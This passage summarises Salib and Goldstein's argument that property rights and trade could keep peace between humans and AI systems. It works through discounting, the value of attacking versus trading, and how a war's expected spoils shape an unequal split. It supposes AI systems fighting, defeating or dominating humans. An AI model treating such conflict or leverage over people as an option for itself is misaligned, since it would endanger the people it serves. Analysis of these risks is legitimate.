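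The result depends on several assumptions. Even with trade, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking, so peace also requires trust. The model leaves out people's tendency to value future gains less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including this would generally just mean more exchanges, but that holds only if the discount is small. If each exchange were worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000, and attacking would be worth more. Parties that traded thousands of times a day might discount each exchange by much less. The prize for a successful attack also stays at 5,000 in the model however rich trade has made the world, though a richer world would be more worth seizing.

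One objection is that property would help AI systems gain the power to defeat us. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI able to win a war may still prefer peace, because war destroys wealth and ends trade. Other commentators expect human labour to become worthless, but an AI could be better than humans at everything and still gain by hiring us, just as a surgeon gains by employing a secretary who types more slowly than she does, because it gives her more time to operate. Salib and Goldstein admit that AI systems might not gain from hiring us if, for example, energy were scarce and the energy needed to keep humans alive were worth more than their work.

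A lasting peace might still be unequal. Salib and Goldstein describe a war between humans and an AI in which each side has a 50 percent chance of winning and the fighting destroys 20 percent of all resources. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so each should accept any peaceful division that gives it more than that. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 95 percent, it could expect 76 percent from fighting and humans only 4 percent. Both sides would then prefer peace to war under any division that gave humans between 4 and 24 percent.

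Salib and Goldstein accept that an arbitrarily powerful AI could defeat humans at no risk and would need nothing from them, so neither the risk of losses in war nor the benefits of trade would restrain it. Humans would then be in the position of Hume's creatures, and their safety would depend on whether the AI cared about them for some other reason.
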